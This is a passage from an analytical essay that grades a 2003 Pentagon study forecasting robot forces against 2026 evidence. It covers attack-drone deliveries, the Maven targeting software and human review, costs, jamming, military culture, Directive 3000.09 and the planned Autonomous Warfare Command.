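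Central Command also gave no number for the aerial drones in the July strikes. For the war as a whole, deliveries suggest that the drones' share was small. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At that rate, with one drone per target, the 1,300 attack drones that Central Command received in 2026 would have lasted little more than a day. The comparison is rough because some drones had arrived in 2025, but it makes it very unlikely that these drones carried out most of the strikes.

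That leaves the lenient version of the study's claim, which is about units. Testing it properly would require a list of the units that fought and the machines each regularly used, which the Pentagon does not publish. But few trucks, attack drones and boats have been delivered, and most small drones still need a pilot, so it seems unlikely that more than half of the units would qualify.

### Whether Maven counts as a robot

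The best argument for a more generous grade is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and select targets. Pentagon leaders have praised its contribution to the Iran campaign, according to Harper, and the military used it for the 1,000 targets in Newsweek's account. Richards had expected some of the study's robots to be software, and Maven is arguably closer to that than anything else the military used in 2026.

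But Maven produces recommendations for people. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose Claude model Maven reportedly used at the time, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Amodei runs a supplier and is outside the chain of command, so his statement is weak evidence about any particular strike. If he is right, humans were in the loop, and Maven fails even the lenient test for software. Crewed aircraft also delivered many of the weapons that Maven helped to aim.

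The speed of the campaign makes the human role harder to judge. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each decision, since many people can review targets at once and planners may have approved some weeks earlier. The pace still raises the same concern as the Vincennes, where nobody challenged the computer.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek described press reports, based on accounts from US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If the findings show that staff approved Maven's suggestions with little scrutiny, it would be reasonable to treat the software as having chosen targets in practice. The lenient grade might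 then change to true, because far more units carried out strikes planned with Maven than ever launched an attack drone.

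## How the study's reasons and recommendation held up

Project Alpha could have been right about why robots would come and what would delay them even if its date was wrong. Its argument about rivals has held up best of its four main arguments for robots. The limits of artificial intelligence did the most, of the obstacles it named, to keep machines dependent on people. Military culture mainly slowed the adoption of uncrewed machines in general.

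### Sparing soldiers

Johnson told Lawlor that one of America's biggest weaknesses was how much it hated losing lives, because an enemy could kill a few soldiers a day until people at home demanded withdrawal. He argued that if the United States lost mainly machines, it could hold out longer, and the enemy would "think twice" about sacrificing lives to destroy them.

Robots have saved some soldiers' lives. A bomb-disposal robot can take a blast that would have killed a technician, and a drone's crew survives when the drone is shot down. Ukraine now relies on ground robots too. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said they had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. On most such missions, the robots deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded along routes where enemy drones target people.

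There is much less evidence that sparing soldiers lets a democracy fight for longer. From 2015 to 2020, roughly 10 to 25 American service members died in Afghanistan each year, compared with almost 500 in 2010, and the United States still withdrew in 2021. Low casualties may have helped the war last 20 years. But deaths fell mainly because Afghan forces took over the ground fighting, so the war is weak evidence about the effect of using robots.

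Johnson's guess about the enemy looks wrong in Ukraine. In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee, told The New York Times that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. Russia kept sending infantry forward anyway, because it wanted the territory the drones were defending.

Johnson saw a benefit in being able to send machines to defend Taiwan, which he thought would remove doubts about whether the United States would act. But a government that expects few casualties may also start wars more readily. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines could "lower the threshold for conflict".

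### Cost

Weiner's article put the lifetime cost of a soldier at about $4 million and said a robot might cost a tenth of that or less. Many current drones cost well under a tenth. A Switchblade costs roughly $100,000, according to Steckler, and most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. The Pentagon could buy about 114 LUCAS attack drones for $4 million.

But the $4 million pays for a soldier's whole career, while an attack drone flies once. A remote-controlled drone also needs a pilot, so buying one doesn't remove a soldier from the payroll. Ukrainian soldiers told a trade publication that a pilot of small attack drones needs about three months to become minimally effective, and US Army operators of larger drones train for at least a year. Large savings would require one person to supervise many machines, which is still uncommon.

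Johnson said the military would have to reconsider using machines if they turned out not to be cheaper than people. He was right that the hardware could be cheap, but nobody has shown that it replaces soldiers at a tenth of the cost.

### Fighting on after heavy losses

According to Johnson, the consensus was that a human force stops being effective once it has lost 35% of its strength, whereas an enemy would have to destroy every robot to stop a robotic force. Robots would also keep advancing under artillery fire and would not stop to rescue one another. A commander could "sacrifice every machine" in a first assault to help the soldiers who followed.

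The 35% figure was doubtful from the start. In 1954 the operations researcher Dorothy Clark studied American infantry battalions in the Second World War and found no fixed percentage of casualties at which they stopped being effective. The more general point, that machines don't panic, is true.

A Ukrainian attack in December 2024 came close to the assault Johnson described. Near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, the Khartiia Brigade sent dozens of expendable ground robots and drones against Russian positions without infantry alongside them. Some of the ground robots carried machine guns, while others laid or cleared mines.

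However, people steered these machines from a distance. A force like this can stop fighting with most of its robots intact if the enemy jams its radio links or kills its operators. It can also run out of ordinary equipment. An American defense company told Steckler that the catapults used to launch larger drones in Ukraine reliably break after about 20 launches. Johnson's argument works best for machines that need little support and no contact with a human, and these are still rare.

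### Rivals

Johnson thought an enemy would eventually use such machines, and that the United States had to be "the very first in the battlespace" with them. His prediction about an enemy has held up well. Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of uncrewed systems a year, Chinese companies have more than 80% of the global commercial drone market, and the United States has copied Iran's Shahed drone.

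The copying makes the second part less convincing. SpektreWorks, the small company that makes LUCAS, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and US forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later, so being second caused little delay for this fairly simple weapon. But Johnson also wanted to be first so that the military could learn how to counter enemy robots, and the delay was more serious there. Most of the systems Central Command received in its large 2026 delivery were for stopping drones that other countries had already built.

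### Power and artificial intelligence

Johnson called reliable, long-lasting power "the longest pole in the tent", meaning the hardest problem. Power still limits small machines, partly because it limits the computers they can carry. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. More sophisticated models, which could reason about a scene, are far too slow for battle. Large aircraft have more room and power, and Steckler expects the computing and sensors for Anduril's uncrewed fighter to be feasible soon.

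Artificial intelligence has been the harder problem. An autonomous weapon has to tell a working tank from a wrecked one and a soldier from a civilian, while the enemy tries to fool it. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by disguising themselves as trees or crouching inside cardboard boxes. In Ukraine, both armies use inflatable decoys and fake bunkers, and some soldiers wear cloaks that hide their body heat.

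Training data is also scarce. The robotaxi company Waymo has collected more than 500,000 hours of driving data in the places where its cars will operate. No military has similar data for a battlefield it has not yet fought on. Even with this data, Waymo uses remote workers to help its cars through difficult situations.

Ukraine is the best test of whether technology or American reluctance was the main problem. It has strong reasons to replace pilots, and it has cut testing and approval of uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Yet it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Steckler found that all uncrewed systems there still needed at least one human pilot. One analyst estimated that at least 80% of a drone mission's success depended on the pilot's skill.

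If autonomous robots had worked well enough by 2025, Ukraine would probably have used them in place of many of those pilots. So the study's forecast would probably have failed even if the Pentagon had been enthusiastic.

### Jamming

The team told Lawlor it was unsure how electronic warfare would affect TACs. Johnson expected some autonomy to let the robots finish their missions after losing contact, as soldiers do. This was one of his better predictions, because jamming became a major reason to make drones more autonomous.

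Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot or block the satellite signals it uses to navigate. Developers in Ukraine responded with terminal guidance, which lets a drone continue toward a target the pilot has already selected. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for about $300 per drone. A 2025 CSIS report that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes were still not very precise.

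In these cases a human still chooses the target, so the weapon is only semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. But *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes reports that Russia's V2U attack drone selects targets itself and works without a radio link. If those reports are accurate, the V2U is an exception to Steckler's finding about human pilots.

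But both armies also kept human pilots in control by using a growing number of drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed by radio. These drones are harder to stop but no more autonomous. Drones that coordinate with each other in swarms might eventually reduce the need for pilots, but in January 2026 The Fourth Law's chief executive called the state of swarming "overstated".

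American forces had less reason to solve the problem of jamming before 2022, because insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan could do little to jam a Predator and remote control worked well. The Switchblade drone performed poorly in Ukraine because its initial testing had not prepared it for the scale of jamming there.

### Military culture

In its 2003 release, the command named military culture as the "greatest hurdle". Johnson described the problem to Lawlor as a "can't do" loop, in which people don't believe robots can do a job, so nobody writes a joint plan for using them. Without a plan there are no experiments, and without experiments nobody can tell engineers what to build. Researchers then abandon the technology that would have proved the skeptics wrong. Richards thought demonstrations would convince at least some skeptics.

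The Army's experience with helicopters and drones supports the study's diagnosis more than its recommendation. In Iraq in 2006, Task Force ODIN paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. Its brigade commander, A.T. Ball, said that mission success rose from 80% when the aircraft operated separately to as much as 95% when they worked together. This was a demonstration in war, although the figures come from the officer in charge.

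According to Steckler, who was an Army aviation officer, the Army did not build on the experiment. It continued to treat drones as support for helicopters. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who led the Army's aviation center, argued against buying many more drones. "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms," he said.

The Army did pair Apaches with another drone, the Shadow, and kept the program going until 2025, even though some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The crews had good reason to, because the Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could. In this case the skeptics were right, and the Army's culture led it to persist with a bad idea. All of these drones had human operators, so the episode is better evidence about uncrewed systems than about autonomy.

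Ukraine's leaders initially resisted both small attack drones and fiber-optic ones, which looked too low-tech. They gave in because soldiers at the front needed the drones and Russia was taking territory. This suggests that culture is a real obstacle, but that a desperate war can remove it fairly quickly. The change in attitude gave Ukraine enormous numbers of drones, though most still needed pilots.

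### Obstacles beyond the study's list

Steckler sorts the barriers to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. The obstacles the study named fall mostly into the first two groups, though the "can't do" loop also covers some of the bureaucracy. In Lawlor's article, Johnson and Richards said little about manufacturing, testing or unit training.

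Those omissions mattered. One manufacturer said building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive" because weapons cannot contain Chinese parts. That is probably exaggerated, but American factories have struggled to make cheap drones in large numbers. Testing can also take years. The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013, only a year after the Navy awarded the contract, but was not cleared for operations until 2019. The Navy decided to get rid of it in 2024.

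Congress can also slow the change. For more than a decade, the Air Force has tried to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one better able to survive jamming. Lawmakers have repeatedly blocked the retirement because they were unhappy with the Air Force's plans for a replacement.

Steckler does not measure how much each barrier contributed, and his paper is mainly about the problems of 2026. He expects a total war with a country like China to weaken most of these barriers but leave some technical and industrial problems unsolved, which fits the evidence from Ukraine.

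### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Pentagon rules don't require a human to approve each shot, so they may explain less of the delay than they seem to. The Department of Defense's 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires only that the weapons' design leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term.

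The directive's policy section does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Most new ones need two rounds of approval, one before formal development and one before fielding, each from three senior officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against incoming weapons and other equipment.

Johnson's robot that returns fire at a gunman would need both approvals, because the exemption for defensive systems covers only those that target equipment. His supply truck would need neither, because the directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles. Even if approved, the robot might have to wait for clearance to fire. Pilots told Steckler that clearance took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Crews can return fire in self-defense without waiting, but the military has no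 rules on whether a machine can act in self-defense.

There is little evidence that the directive itself, which did not exist until 2012, held robots back. Shortly before the 2023 revision, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The rules may still have discouraged some offices from proposing weapons that would need the review. But advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version was helpful, partly because it came with a flowchart showing which weapons needed approval.

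The rules may be changing. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI memo that apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The directive itself remained in place, and Steckler still listed it as policy in August. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by September 3 and a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

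### An office for robotics

The study mainly recommended an office at the Department of Defense level to coordinate robotics across the services. The Pentagon had already run a Joint Robotics Program since 1990, but it dealt with ground vehicles. This partial coordination had not solved the problem by 2003, when Johnson complained that the services were still developing robots independently.

More recent evidence is mixed. Replicator had leadership from the top of the Pentagon but no budget line of its own. The services supplied the money and insisted on using their existing contracts, and two separate offices managed different parts of the Switchblade purchase. Officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucratic hurdles like these were a key reason for its poor results. This evidence supports having a central office, provided that the office controls money.

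Putting a single office in charge of a program for several services does not guarantee that it will run on time or on budget. One office has managed the F-35 fighter for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps since 2001, and the program has still had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

The Pentagon has gone well beyond what Project Alpha asked for. In mid-2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston describes as the military's 12th combatant command (*Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026). It is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", which are powers normally held by a service such as the Army.

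The recommendation therefore looks sensible, but the timing of the Autonomous Warfare Command undermines part of Johnson's theory. He wanted a joint vision to come first and speed up the technology. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth instead presented the command as a response to recent advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and drew on Ukraine's experience. Nobody can know whether a strong office in 2003 would have brought the robots sooner. It could have reduced duplication and bought more uncrewed systems, but it probably could not have produced the AI that Ukraine still lacked two decades later.

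The command is also still mostly a plan. A November 30 memo called for it to begin operating on October 1, 2027, and set a January 7 deadline for choosing a commander, Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Creating the command requires legislation, but if Congress doesn't pass any, the memo allows Hegseth to delegate his existing powers. That could leave something closer to the coordinating office that Project Alpha proposed.
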